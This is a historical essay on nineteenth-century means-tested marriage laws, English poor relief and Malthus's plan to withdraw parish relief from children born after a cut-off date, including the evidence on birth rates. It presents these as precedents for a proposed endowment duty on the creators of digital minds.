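# Means-tested marriage laws and Malthus's poor-relief plan as precedents for endowment duties on creators of digital minds

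## Who had to support the poor, and why that led to controls on marriage

Means-tested marriage laws required a couple to prove that they could support a family before they could marry. Many communities in the German states and the Habsburg monarchy enforced such laws in the nineteenth century. In England, where parish officers had no legal power to stop a wedding, the economist Thomas Robert Malthus proposed in 1803 that anyone could marry, but that children born after a set date would have no claim on public relief. In both cases, a local community had to support its poor, including children, but the neighbours who paid for this support could not decide how many children there would be.

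A recent proposal would place an endowment duty on anyone who creates a digital mind (a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter for its own sake). The creator would have to set aside the resources the mind will need before creating it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) sketches one version, a bond posted before creation, because digital minds could multiply so fast that a basic income open to all of them would soon exhaust public funds.

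### Relief in the English parish

Parliament made poor relief compulsory in Acts of 1597–98 and 1601, after four bad harvests in a row had brought famine conditions. The system was run locally, as the economic historian George Boyer describes in *English Poor Laws*. Overseers in each parish, the basic unit of local government, levied a property tax called the poor rate and used it to set able-bodied people to work, apprentice poor children and pay cash to those too old or ill to earn. *The 1601 Poor Relief Act* made parents, grandparents and children responsible for supporting a poor relative if they could afford it. When they could not, the parish provided bread, clothing, fuel, rent or money.

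This support, parish relief, was a legal obligation. The legal historian Lorie Charlesworth stresses that the common law enforced it, and that the people who ran the system were personally liable and faced formal sanctions for misconduct. So a parish that did not want to pay for someone had to show that the person belonged somewhere else.

The Settlement Act of 1662 gave each person one parish of settlement and let a parish remove a newcomer within forty days of arrival if its officers thought him "likely to be chargeable". Parishes could also remove any outsider who asked for relief. Adam Smith thought the law seriously restricted the movement of labour. Boyer finds that parishes used it selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families, so overseers were already judging newcomers by what they and their children might cost the parish. In 1795 Parliament ended the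 power to remove people who had not yet applied for relief.

In the seventeenth century most recipients of parish relief had been elderly people, orphans, and widows with young children. By the 1790s, in the rural south and east, a growing share were working-age men whose wages would not feed a family. On May 6, 1795, the Berkshire magistrates met at Speenhamland to respond to the high price of bread. They declined to fix wages by law, but urged farmers to pay more and promised allowances to "all poor and industrious men and their families", according to the resolution reproduced on The Victorian Web. Under such a scale, the head of a household could count on a minimum weekly income whether or not he had work, and the amount rose with the price of bread and the size of his family.

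"Speenhamland" later became a name for the whole system, a little misleadingly, since magistrates mostly used these scales in years of high prices and dropped them afterwards. Child allowances lasted longer. Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, used two official surveys to calculate their value. About three-quarters of rural parishes paid them in 1824 and about half in 1832, with higher shares in the grain-growing southeast. Of the southeastern parishes that paid in 1832, 36 percent began when a labourer had three children under ten or twelve, 43 percent at the fourth child, and 21 percent at the fifth or later. Parishes usually paid one and a half shillings a week for each child from that point on, or £3.9 a year. A labourer earned about £28 a year, so each additional child who qualified raised the family's income by roughly 14 percent.

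William Pitt, the prime minister, had wanted to go further. *Thomas Robert Malthus*, a set of notes from the University of Leicester on Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, describes Pitt's bill. It would have entitled every poor man who could not support himself to a weekly sum for each child beyond the second, and every widow to the same for each child beyond the first. The bill died in 1797. Almost nobody but Pitt defended it, and he did so diffidently. Malthus granted that the bill looked benevolent, but objected that it shared the defect of all such schemes, "tending to increase the population without increasing the means of its support".

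### Belonging to a community in the German-speaking states

In the German-speaking states, the claim to relief depended on a settlement right (*Heimatrecht*), which was legal membership of a particular community. Under Austria's statute of December 1863, this right gave its holder undisturbed residence in the community and a claim to poor relief there. Only citizens of the state could hold it, and each could hold it in only one community.

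The Bavarian law of 1825 distinguished an original, an acquired and an assigned *Heimat*, according to *Der Begriff Heimat in den Verordnungen des Königreichs Bayern* (2018). People normally acquired it by establishing a household in a community, possibly followed by marriage, or by special contract. In some places newcomers could pay for admission. Lanzinger (2003), in *The House as a Demographic Factor?*, studied Innichen, a market town in the Tyrolean Alps, where the community's representatives decided each application separately. They welcomed apothecaries and barbers, whose services the town needed, and otherwise preferred men with money. Around 1800 the fee, which a local historian put at five cows, was one and a half times the night watchman's annual earnings.

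For a council, though, the cheapest way to deal with outsiders was to stop them from becoming members, which people did through marriage and birth. *Right of Domicile*, on the genealogy site My Czech Roots, explains that in the Czech lands after 1849 a wife took her husband's home community, legitimate children took their father's, and illegitimate children took their mother's. If a day labourer from village A married a maidservant from village B, A became responsible for supporting her and any children they had if the family fell into poverty, and B no longer had to support her. If they didn't marry and she had a child, B was responsible for both mother and child.

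So the bridegroom's village had a reason to refuse the marriage, even though the bride's village had a reason to want it approved. Lanzinger found slight evidence of this in Innichen, where two men whom the town would not ordinarily have wanted got citizenship at a reduced fee. Each married a woman who already had an illegitimate child. She interprets the two cases as ones where interests within the community coincided, and those interests presumably included saving money on relief.

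Relief costs were a motive for marriage controls but cannot fully explain them. England had no such controls, though between 1795 and 1834 it spent markedly more on relief than the continent did, both per head and as a share of national product. *A Two-Tiered Demographic System* (Guinnane and Ogilvie 2013) helps explain the controls in Württemberg, a kingdom in southwest Germany. Local elites there kept people they saw as "high welfare risks", and others they simply thought undesirable, from marrying or settling. They had this power because the rulers were short of money and traded privileges for support. Guilds got monopolies, and communities got state backing for their power to regulate marriage, settlement and much else in daily life.

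English ratepayers had no such bargain, and the most powerful of them may not have wanted one. Farmers who hired labour dominated most rural vestries, the meetings that ran parish business. In grain country they laid men off in the slack months and left them on poor relief until harvest, so shopkeepers and family farmers paid part of the cost of keeping a workforce available. Boyer attributes some of the rise in relief spending to this practice. Because the farmers who hired labour needed many workers at harvest, they had little to gain from preventing labourers from marrying.

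### Poverty and population after 1800

English relief spending rose from 1.0 percent of national product in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20. In 1802–03 between 15 and 23 percent of the population in the grain-producing southern counties received relief, against less than 10 percent in the north. Malthus blamed the poor law itself. He believed that relief weakened the "preventive check", his term for whatever holds down births, above all late marriage. A labourer had no reason for prudence, he wrote, "because the parish is bound to provide for all who are born". The Royal Commission whose report led to the new Poor Law of 1834 similarly wrote of the single man's income that "he has only to marry, and it increases".

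Economic historians have since found other reasons why so many people were on poor relief. Real wages of farm labourers in fifteen southern grain counties fell by an average of 19 percent between 1767–70 and 1795 and then stayed low for decades. Wives and children also lost income as wool spinning declined at the same time. The two accounts are compatible, because falling wages can explain why parishes began to pay for children even if the payments then led to more children.

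The German state of Württemberg grew from 640,000 inhabitants in 1797 to 1.7 million in 1849 partly because it took in new territories in the Napoleonic reorganization of 1806, so single places give a better idea of population growth. Guinnane and Ogilvie followed two neighbouring communities there. Between 1800 and 1850, the village of Ebhausen grew from about 1,000 people to 1,600, while the small town of Wildberg grew from 1,700 to 1,800. Both had lost much of their export trade in woollen cloth and were going back to farming and local crafts. In the part of Tyrol around Innichen, the population hardly changed between 1754 and 1834.

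Officials nevertheless worried about pauperization, the slide of whole groups of working people into dependence on relief. Lanzinger notes that the Habsburg government had the poor of Vienna and Prague in mind when it tied marriage to property or a minimum income in 1820. Some of the strongest support, however, came from rural Salzburg and Tyrol.

### Permission, withdrawal and payment in advance

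A community that wanted to limit what it might owe to children not yet born had three ways to do so. They differed in who paid if a family turned out to be poor after all.

Under a system of prior permission, a couple applies to the local authorities for a marriage permit (*politischer Ehekonsens*) and offers proof of means, such as property, a trade, a steady income or savings. Officials must guess the couple's earnings over decades from what they have when they apply. If the officials approve a couple who later become poor, the community still has to pay for their support, because the family keeps its settlement right. A couple who are refused may separate, emigrate or have children anyway.

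Withdrawing public support does not restrict marriage itself. Malthus's plan denied relief to children born after a stated date, so officials did not have to judge anyone's prospects. Its weakness is that if parents ignore the warning, the authority must either grant relief anyway or deny it to a child who had no part in the decision.

With provision paid in advance, the parent or creator hands over money or assets before the new being exists, and someone holds them for its needs. The child's support then no longer depends on the parents' luck or the parish's generosity. But someone still has to set the sum, and for anyone who cannot raise it, the requirement has the same effect as a refused permit.

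English parishes used a similar instrument for illegitimate children. When an unmarried woman became pregnant, magistrates examined her to get the father's name, and the man had to sign a bastardy bond. *Bastardy Bonds*, from London Lives, reproduces one dated April 28, 1775, in which Thomas Kidder, the father, and William Tasker bound themselves for £80 over the pregnancy of Elizabeth Burr. Tasker co-signed because few men could cover that much alone; £80 was nearly three years' earnings for a farm labourer even at 1832 rates. Kidder promised to pay the money if he failed to support the child, rather than depositing it in advance. Because he made this promise after conception, the bond could settle only who would pay for the child.

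The Royal Commission's report of 1834, in the chapter that Econlib reprints as *Bastardy*, describes what could happen to a man without friends or savings. Magistrates sent an Exeter apprentice, not yet eighteen, to the house of correction because he could not give security. The woman was three months pregnant. He denied the accusation, but the law did not let the magistrates investigate whether he was telling the truth. The commissioners wanted these laws abolished and chose cases that supported their view, so this one shows what a demand for security could mean for someone who had none, but gives little evidence of how often this happened. Chasing fathers for weekly payments after the birth was often unprofitable. One of the commission's informants estimated that parishes failed to recover between a third and a half of the money, and another that they recovered no more than a fifth.

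### Two ways of counting births outside marriage

Couples who could not marry did not necessarily stop having children, so judging the permit laws requires counting births outside marriage. Historians measure these in two ways. The illegitimacy ratio is the share of all births that occur outside marriage. The non-marital fertility rate is the number of births outside marriage in a year per 1,000 unmarried women of childbearing age.

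The ratio can mislead because it can rise even when no more children are born outside marriage. In a district with 1,000 births a year, 100 of them outside marriage, the ratio is 10 percent. If the council refuses many marriage permits and births to married couples fall from 900 to 600, while births outside marriage stay at 100, the ratio rises to 14.3 percent (100 out of 700).

The rate can also mislead, because refusing permits leaves more women unmarried. Suppose the district started with 5,000 unmarried women of childbearing age and 100 births outside marriage, a rate of 20 per 1,000. If refusals raise the number of unmarried women to 6,000 and there are still 100 births, the rate falls to 16.7 in the same year the ratio goes up. If the additional 1,000 women have children at the old rate, births outside marriage rise to 120 and the rate stays at 20.

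## Malthus's plan to end relief for children born after a set date

Malthus first proposed ending parish relief all at once. In the first edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he called for "the total abolition of all the present parish-laws", which would at least let labourers settle wherever they could find more work and better pay. He offered this only as a palliative, because he thought no human ingenuity could remove the distress of the poor.

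The second edition, published in 1803, was about four times as long as the first and somewhat gentler. Malthus wrote in its preface, reprinted in *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions*, that he had tried to soften some of the first edition's harshest conclusions. He now thought people could limit their numbers without vice or misery through "moral restraint", which meant putting off marriage until they could support a family and abstaining from sex until then. He believed the poor laws undermined this restraint, but so many people depended on them that he thought no humane person could propose "their immediate abolition". So he looked for a way to end relief gradually.

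One suggestion was to freeze the total that parishes could raise. Malthus thought this unjust however they divided the money. If they paid in full until it ran out, people who fell into distress later would get nothing while their neighbours still received support. If they shared it among everyone in need, people who had done nothing wrong would see their relief shrink as numbers grew, possibly until they starved. A cap also left the legal right to relief in place, and he believed the country was "bound in justice and honour formally to disclaim" that right before reducing relief. He therefore proposed ending the right only for children born after a set future date.

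### The terms of the plan

Under Malthus's plan, no child of a marriage made more than a year after the law's date, and no illegitimate child born more than two years after it, would ever be entitled to parish relief. If Parliament had passed the law on January 1, 1804, it would have denied relief to the children of couples who married after January 1, 1805, and to illegitimate children born after January 1, 1806.

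A legitimate child's entitlement depended on the date of the parents' wedding. A couple who married in December 1804 could go on having entitled children for twenty years, while a couple who married two months later would have none. Malthus did not explain why illegitimate children got a longer delay. He probably used their date of birth because there was no wedding to count from, and two years roughly matches the rule for legitimate children, since the first children conceived in the new marriages would be born from about October 1805.

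Everyone already alive would keep their claim to relief, except a man who married after the notice without a prospect of supporting a family. The rule itself mentions only children, but Malthus's commentary refuses such a man all parish relief. The children covered by the rule would have no claim, whatever their parents' prospects at marriage. If a skilled man married on good wages and then fell ill, his children would have no more claim than those of a man who had married with nothing.

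Malthus expected the poor rates to begin falling rapidly within a few years and to disappear before long. The second prediction was optimistic even under the terms of his plan, because a woman who married at twenty in 1804 could have had her last child in 1829, and that child could have claimed relief in old age in the 1890s.

The clergyman of each parish would read a short address after the banns, the church announcement that a couple intended to marry, so that nobody could plead ignorance. He would tell people that every man had to support his own children and that marrying without a prospect of doing so was wrong, even immoral. He would also say that public relief had harmed the poor themselves and that the country had to give it up.

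The essayist William Hazlitt mocked this address in an anonymous reply to Malthus, published in 1807 and reprinted in *The Collected Works of William Hazlitt* (1902). He asked whether the curate would have to warn a squire worth £100,000 not to leave his children to the parish, and what couple would turn back after reaching the church. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because unmarried people in the congregation would have heard the address many times before their own banns.

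An illegitimate child born after the cut-off would depend on its parents or, if they did not support it, on private charity. If the parents deserted it, the state would punish them but would not take the child in. Malthus wrote that an infant was of little value to society, "as others will immediately supply its place", and mattered mainly as an object of its parents' affection. He added that children taken in by the parish generally died within the year, at least in London. In his view the loss was the same, but so many people shared the blame that no one felt responsible.

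Malthus expected few desertions once the rule was in force. He thought men ran away because they knew the parish would provide, and he had once heard a hard-working man propose to leave a wife and six children for that reason. If a man knew that the woman and child depended on him alone, Malthus scarcely believed "there are ten men breathing so atrocious as to desert them". He was willing to let the state force fathers to pay, as parishes already tried to do with bastardy bonds, but he thought general knowledge of the new rule would work better. He objected strongly when parish officers threatened an unmarried father with jail until he married the mother, because he thought this profaned the marriage ceremony and usually left the parish with three or four children to support instead of one.

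Private charity would then be the only help left. Malthus thought donors could cope with the number of people in extreme want, and that the main difficulty would be to stop donors from giving so freely that they encouraged idleness. Hazlitt thought this was contradictory, because the threat of hunger could not change anyone's behaviour while people could still hope for charity. For the threat to work, he argued, magistrates would have to stop neighbours from feeding the family. Malthus could reply that uncertain help is a weaker encouragement than a legal right to relief. But the more dependable charity became, the more it would resemble the system he wanted to end.

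### Why Malthus thought relief made more people poor

Malthus argued that without parish relief, a young labourer deciding whether to marry has to consider whether he could afford to feed his children. Relief takes away what Malthus called "that heavy responsibility", so he marries sooner and has more children. When they grow up, they compete for work and wages fall. Families who used to get by then apply to the parish too, and their children can marry expecting the same support.

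Malthus thought relief also lowered real wages more quickly, by raising the price of food. He knew of a man with a family who normally earned ten shillings a week, spent perhaps eight on a bushel of flour and had two left. During the food shortages around 1800, the parish gave him another fourteen shillings a week. Flour now cost twenty-two shillings a bushel, so he bought the same amount as before and again had two shillings left. Malthus argued that when parishes gave many families money in this way, the families bid up the price of a supply that could not grow until the next harvest. Those just above the poor suffered most, because they had to pay the higher price without any relief, and some of them ended up needing parish relief themselves.

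Hazlitt answered that the man would have been far worse off without the allowance. At twenty-two shillings a bushel, his wages would have bought less than half of what his family normally ate. Hazlitt also argued that if the poor had more money, the rich would have to cut back on something. Malthus's argument about prices works best for a single bad year, when the stock of grain is nearly fixed. But in such a year somebody has to eat less whatever the parish does, and Hazlitt saw no reason why it should be the poorest.

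Malthus's remedy was for labourers to marry later, so that employers would eventually have fewer of them to choose from and would have to pay more. In the sixth edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1826), he accepted that this meant "a market rather understocked with labour", and wrote that the whole value of delayed marriage came from this shortage. He thought rich people who would not put up with so slight an inconvenience could not be serious about helping the poor.

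The sequence depends on the labourer's initial decision, and Malthus's own evidence about that decision was mixed. He noted that parishes often gave relief so meanly and insultingly that the more thoughtful labourers did not want to marry if it meant relying on relief. Economic historians have since used parish records to test whether relief nevertheless raised the number of births.

### Why he would not forbid marriage

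Under the plan, a man who wanted to marry with no prospect of supporting a family would have "the most perfect liberty so to do". Malthus thought such a marriage clearly immoral, but he did not think society could justly prevent or punish it. Want would punish the man directly and severely, while society would feel the effects only remotely. Malthus considered it a miserable ambition to take over the work and the odium of the executioner "when nature will govern and punish for us".

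Malthus also saw the plan as ending an interference with marriage. He wrote that he asked only for every man to be left to his own free choice and be responsible to God for any harm he did. He thought England was a long way from that because the poor laws encouraged people to marry.

Unlike a permit system, the plan leaves the decision to the couple. They probably know more than a council about their health, their savings and how hard they are willing to work, and a council cannot use the rule to keep out people it dislikes. But they also bear the whole risk, which a community shares when it grants a permit. If they become poor, their children have no claim on anyone but them, even if the parents were careful and had bad luck.

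This case against marriage bans holds only once relief has ended. While a parish must support every child, much of the cost of an imprudent marriage falls on ratepayers, so society no longer feels it only remotely. The German and Austrian communities that controlled marriage were in that position because they owed relief to anyone with a settlement right. Malthus's argument gave them no reason to stop refusing marriage permits unless they also stopped paying relief. He believed that no part of Germany was rich enough for an extensive system of parish relief, and that this left labourers in some parts better off than English ones. John Stuart Mill later defended the communities' marriage laws outright.

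### The objection that the plan punished children

Malthus wrote that want would punish the person who had married imprudently, but he left out the children. Later in the same chapter, he acknowledged that it might seem hard for a mother and her children, "who have been guilty of no particular crime themselves", to suffer for the father's conduct.

Part of his answer was theological. In the Ten Commandments, God declares that he will visit the sins of the fathers upon the children, and Malthus thought human society could not work in any other way. He argued that everyone gains from their parents' virtues and suffers from their vices, and that only a perpetual miracle could prevent this. He was right that parents' conduct affects their children, but it doesn't follow that a parish should refuse to reduce the harm, and Malthus himself allowed private donors to reduce it.

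His argument about incentives is stronger. Malthus held that many men who do not care what their habits do to themselves still care what happens to their children. He asked how many men would leave their families if the families would not suffer for it. In his view, the danger to children protects children in general, because it keeps fathers at home and makes couples wait to marry. But the danger has to be real to deter anyone, and it falls on the children whose parents were not deterred.

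Malthus concluded that nobody would be "either deceived or injured", because everyone would have had fair notice, but the notice went to the parents, not the children. Hazlitt quoted the sentence in which the laws of nature doom a man and his family for disobeying their warnings, and objected in brackets that the family had disobeyed nothing. By the same reasoning, he wrote, the children of thieves ought to be hanged, or at least brought up to follow their parents to the gallows. He also attacked the passage on deserted infants, in which Malthus would have the state punish parents for cruelty to a child because the child was dear to them, but let society leave the same child to starve because it was not dear to society.

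Hazlitt doubted that the plan would last. In a satirical scene, he imagined a mother asking why her children should starve when the squire's lady kept half a dozen lapdogs. Her husband would ask the parson, who would have no good answer, and before long a crowd would burn Malthus's book and bring back the poor laws. A government that has promised to let some families go hungry will come under pressure to break its promise as soon as people see the hunger. Parents who expect the government to give way have much less reason to heed the notice.

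Hazlitt called the poor laws bad and said they should be abolished if this could be done humanely, but he thought Malthus had confused cause and effect. In his view, poor rates had gone up because the price of provisions had risen enormously while wages had hardly moved. This explanation fits the fall in farm labourers' real wages before 1795.

Samuel Whitbread, a Whig member of Parliament, raised a different worry in a speech on February 19, 1807 (Hansard, *Poor-Laws Bill*). He warned that Malthus's doctrine could leave a person's heart "hardened against the distresses of his fellow creatures" (extract in Ragged University, *Parliamentary Mention of Malthus*, 2023). Someone who learned that vice and misery would always exist might give up trying to reduce them. Hazlitt had a similar fear, but he also disliked Whitbread's bill, which he thought would make the poor the wards of the rich.

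The philosopher William Godwin, whose hopes for human improvement had provoked Malthus's first *Essay*, attacked the plan's premise that population presses on the food supply. In *Of Population* (1820), he considered Hispaniola before the Spanish conquest, which he estimated had three million people. He calculated that if Malthus's principle were true, each generation there would have produced six million children, and four and a half million of them would have had to die before puberty for the population to stay level. Yet even the conquerors described the island as peaceful and prosperous. If Godwin was right, parishes had no need to refuse relief to some children as a warning to other parents.

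Godwin also wrote that the most populous parts of the world had never thought of discouraging marriage, and that the idea was original to Malthus. Godwin was wrong about central Europe, where local elites in Württemberg were already blocking marriages and the Habsburg government tied marriage to property or a minimum income the year his book came out.

### What Malthus changed afterwards

The most notorious passage of the 1803 edition appeared only in that edition. Collins reprints it in full in *Malthus and the feast*. Malthus wrote that a man whose parents cannot feed him and whose labour nobody wants has "no claim of right to the smallest portion of food". In Malthus's metaphor, there is no place for him at "nature's mighty feast", and nature tells him to leave. If some guests take pity and make room for him, others arrive demanding the same favour, until there is no longer enough for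 anyone.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Collins quotes, blamed the general rejection of Malthus on this one paragraph. That seems too simple, because much of what Hazlitt attacked in 1807 was the plan itself, which Malthus kept.

Malthus toned down the plan's language. Hazlitt copied out long stretches of the early text, so readers can easily compare it with the sixth edition of 1826, the last in Malthus's lifetime.

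| Subject | Early text, as Hazlitt quoted it | 1826 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for marrying without prospects | "the punishment of severe want" | "the punishment of want" |
| What the laws of nature doom the man and his family to do | "starve" | "suffer" |
| Private charity for him | donors should give "very sparingly" | he is left to its "uncertain support" |
| Scope for charity under the plan | "less than it is at present" | probably "not be greater than it is at present" |
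| A deserted infant's value to society | "of no value" | "of little value" |

The 1826 version kept the plan's terms: the one-year and two-year delays, the clergyman's address and the refusal of parish relief. According to the editorial introduction to *Parallel Chapters*, most of Malthus's later changes improved the style, but some met objections with "more carefully guarded statement". The changes to the plan look like the second kind. Malthus no longer wrote that nature had doomed the family to starve, though a family could still go hungry under the plan.

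Malthus conceded little to his critics in print. In an appendix to *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, he dismissed most of what they had published as "illiberal declamation" and said he would mainly answer objections raised in conversation. Experience seems to have moved him more. In a chapter of the 1826 edition on the distress of 1815–17, he argued that those years proved the country could not keep its promise to support and employ everyone in need. But he also granted that the relief given in those years had fulfilled a moral duty and done "great good".

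In 1807 Malthus had answered Whitbread in a forty-page pamphlet, *A letter to Samuel Whitbread, Esq. M.P.* Since Whitbread's bill would have kept the poor laws, much of the pamphlet was about how to run them. Malthus objected most to a proposal for parishes to build cottages. Labourers who could not find a house had to put off marrying, and he thought this was one reason the poor laws had not encouraged marriage as much as his theory implied. The *Essay* of 1826 likewise includes "the checks to marriage, which the laws themselves create" among the things that had saved England from ruin.

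This was a considerable concession. English parishes had no legal power to refuse a marriage, but some could make it hard for a couple to set up house, because landowners who paid poor rates had a reason to keep cottages scarce.

Parliament never enacted Malthus's plan, though he had influential followers, including the economist David Ricardo in 1817 and the writer Harriet Martineau in 1833 (HET Website, *Malthusian Social Policy*). The Poor Law of 1834 changed the conditions on which people could get relief but set no cut-off date for children. An editorial note to Jeremy Bentham's *Observation on the Poor Bill* remarks that neither Malthus nor Ricardo had seen the new law's main principle when they opposed compulsory relief.

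## What happens to births when relief is given or withheld

Malthus's cut-off rule could reduce births only if couples thought about parish support when they decided whether to marry or have another child. Historians still disagree about whether English labourers did.

The first researchers to test whether poor relief affected births compared whole counties. G. Talbot Griffith in 1926, and Blackmore and Mellonie soon afterwards, found that relief made no difference to birth rates between 1801 and 1831. J. T. Krause concluded in 1958 that relief was associated with high fertility, at least in 1817–21. According to Boyer's review of the debate, the historian James Huzel found the same faults in all of these studies. Each parish ran its own relief, so county averages mixed parishes that paid allowances with parishes that did not. The researchers had also sorted the counties somewhat arbitrarily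 and ignored the other factors that affect births.

### Comparing parishes before 1834

Huzel instead used parish figures in a 1980 article. He found that in most of 22 parishes that had abolished allowances, births and marriages rose afterwards while infant mortality fell. He also compared 11 Kent parishes that paid both child allowances and wage supplements with 18 that paid neither, and compared 49 Kent parishes in five groups sorted by their policy on child allowances. Huzel suggested that Malthus's claim should "be turned on its head", since allowances did not go with more births in any comparison and, if anything, went with fewer births and marriages and more infant deaths.

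Boyer suggests that a parish might have stopped paying allowances because wages had risen or food had become cheaper, and that labourers who were better off would also have married sooner. That explanation is simpler than supposing that paying people for having children led them to have fewer, which would be strange. The Kent comparisons have a similar weakness. If poor parishes were more likely to pay allowances, and poverty itself discouraged marriage, parishes that paid allowances would have low birth rates even if the allowances raised births.

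Boyer tried to separate the effect of child allowances from the effects of local conditions. He gathered data on all 214 parishes in twelve southeastern counties for which he could find it, and ran a regression on the number of births per 100 families in 1826–30. A regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Besides child allowances, he included labourers' annual income, population density, infant mortality, the number of families per inhabited house, and whether labourers had allotments or work in cottage industry.

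Parishes that began paying allowances at the third child had birth rates 25 percent higher than parishes without allowances, other things equal. Where payments began at the fourth child or later, birth rates were 17 percent higher. Birth rates were 2.8 percent lower where there were 10 percent more families per house, which fits what Malthus told Whitbread about scarce cottages. Allotments had no effect, but most were smaller than a quarter of an acre. The plan that had worried Malthus would have given labourers half an acre for potatoes, plus grazing for a cow or two.

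A 10 percent increase in income also raised births by 4.4 percent. On that basis, an unconditional allowance worth 14 percent of a labourer's earnings would have raised births by only about 6 percent, so most of the estimated effect must come from making the allowance conditional on having another child. Modern research tends to find the same thing. *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty* (2024), a study of Poland, notes that families usually respond very little to extra income and much more to a change in what a child costs them.

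The size of the effect Boyer estimated depends on how he corrected for errors in the records. He measured infant mortality as deaths per 100 births. If a clergyman missed some births, his parish would seem to have a low birth rate and high infant mortality, and the two would appear linked even if they were not. Boyer rearranged his equation to remove this false link. Without the correction, the effects are 13, 11 and 9 percent instead of 25, 17 and 17, and the 9 percent effect is not statistically significant. The correction makes sense, but it relies on an assumption that only narrowly passed his test (a statistic of 3.63, where anything above 3.89 would have failed). It seems safer to say that allowances were associated with birth rates between 9 and 25 percent higher.

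Birth rates were as high in parishes where payments began at the fifth child as in those where they began at the fourth. This is also hard to explain, because payments that began at the fifth child were worth so little. Boyer calculated what a family would receive if it had a child every two and a half years and the parish counted only children under ten. Where payments began at the third child, that child's birth brought an allowance worth £17.7, or 63 percent of a year's earnings. Where they began at the fourth, the fourth child's birth brought £9.4. Where they began at the fifth, the family would get nothing, because the eldest would be ten by the time the fifth was born.

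Boyer suggests that such parishes may have counted older children, or that mothers may have breastfed for less time and so had children closer together, but he had no data to check either idea. Parishes with allowances may also have differed from the others in some way his variables missed, in which case the money did not cause all of the 17 percent.

Malthus could also have had the causation backwards, if parishes introduced allowances because they already had many large families. To test this, Boyer predicted each parish's policy from its distance from London and the share of its workforce in farming, and found no sign that birth rates had driven the policy. The test is not conclusive, because distance from London was a poor predictor and dependence on farming could have affected births in other ways.

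If Boyer's main estimates hold for the whole country, child allowances raised the English birth rate by about 14 percent in 1824 and 9 percent in 1832. Boyer calculated that without the allowances, births relative to population would have fallen by 6 to 9 percent between about 1781 and 1821. The ratio instead rose by 14.4 percent in one reconstruction and 6.4 percent in another. The calculation applies the southeastern results to every region and uses the larger, corrected effects, so its result is probably near the top of the plausible range.

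### Marriage in the 1851 census

Malthus thought that allowances raised births mainly by leading people to marry earlier. Nobody could check this properly with the first four censuses, taken between 1801 and 1831, because they did not break the population down by age, sex and marital status. The 1851 census did, and Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used it to compare marriage patterns in counties where many men were farm labourers and allowances had been common with those in other counties. They concluded that Malthus was mistaken.

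One of the two studies has probably missed something. Boyer counted births, and could not tell whether allowances led couples to marry earlier or led married couples to have more children. If only the second happened, the marriage figures would show no effect and both studies could be right. But Boyer cites Wrigley's earlier finding that fertility within marriage hardly changed in England between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, whereas marriage varied a great deal. The average age at which women first married fell from 24.7 in the last quarter of the eighteenth century to 23.7 in the first quarter of the nineteenth. If allowances had a large effect on births, it should therefore have come through marriage.

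The main weakness of Boyer's study is that he had to use births per family, because the 1831 census did not record age in enough detail for him to calculate births per woman of childbearing age. A parish with many young couples would have more births per 100 families than one with many elderly couples, even if both paid the same relief. Wrigley and Smith avoided this problem because they had ages in five-year groups.

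The 1851 census came seventeen years after Parliament reformed the poor law. A woman aged 25 in 1851 had grown up and married under the new system. A woman aged 48 had spent her twenties under the old one, but the census recorded only whether she had married, not when. The census is therefore better evidence of lasting differences between counties than of the effect of allowances that had mostly ended.

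Counties are also a coarse unit for this purpose, as Huzel had pointed out in 1969. In 1824 more than 90 percent of southeastern parishes paid child allowances, compared with three-quarters of all rural parishes. Suppose allowances raised births by 20 percent, and that 90 percent of parishes paid them in one county and 70 percent in another. The counties' birth rates would then differ by less than 4 percent, which other differences between the counties could easily hide.

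Simple comparisons of relief spending and population growth can be misleading. *Indoor and outdoor poor relief in late 18th- early 19th century Suffolk* (Richard Smith, 2016) reports that Suffolk spent 18s 4d per head on relief in 1831, against an English average of 10s 1d, yet its population had grown more slowly than average since 1802. In the east, where most parishes shared workhouses run under strict rules, population grew by 37 percent between 1781 and 1821. In the west, where parishes had not joined together and relief cost ratepayers far more, it grew by only 24 percent.

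Smith attributes the difference to the local economy. The west had lost its cloth industry, and its large farms paid low wages and laid men off in winter, so more people needed relief and fewer had good reason to stay or start a family. Because migration also affects population growth, these figures do not prove that allowances had no effect on births. They show that poverty can increase relief and hold population down at the same time, which is a reason to prefer Boyer's method to a plain comparison of places.

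Labourers may also have found allowances too unreliable to plan around. Wrigley and Smith cite Samantha Shave, who linked poor law accounts to parish registers in Motcombe, Dorset, and argued that a large family there could not be certain of regular weekly or monthly payments. Even Malthus, whom Smith quotes, wrote in 1806 that he would "not presume to say positively" that the poor laws encouraged population.

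Boyer's study remains the best evidence that child allowances raised births, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that the allowances made people marry earlier, as Malthus believed, is much weaker.

### Cutting relief after 1834

Under the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, able-bodied people who wanted relief were supposed to enter a workhouse to get it, which meant the end of child allowances for families living at home. Unlike Malthus's plan, the Act applied to children already born, whose parents had received no warning, and it kept the legal right to relief, though on harsher terms.

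Supporters of the Act soon declared success. One account reproduced by The Victorian Web credited the new principle with having "arrested the increase of population". Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, tested a version of this claim on 6,948 mostly rural parishes. Because the Act imposed national standards, it cut spending sharply in generous parishes and hardly affected those that had been paying little. Average spending per head fell from £1.07 to £0.68 in parishes that had spent more than £0.60 per head, and from £0.42 to £0.40 in the rest.

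Clark and Page found no link between relief cuts and population growth when they used spending before the Act to predict how much each parish would cut, so that later changes in the local economy could not affect the result. In the raw figures, parishes where relief fell by £0.50 a head or more grew by 12 percent between 1831 and 1841, compared with 8 percent for the others. This resembles what Huzel found in the parishes that gave up allowances. But a parish where work was plentiful after 1834 would have needed less relief and also attracted or kept more people. Clark and Page's finding supports Boyer's explanation of Huzel's result.

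The cuts in relief had no detectable effect on population growth. But Clark and Page did not count births separately, so births could have fallen somewhat without showing in their figures if fewer people also left the parish.

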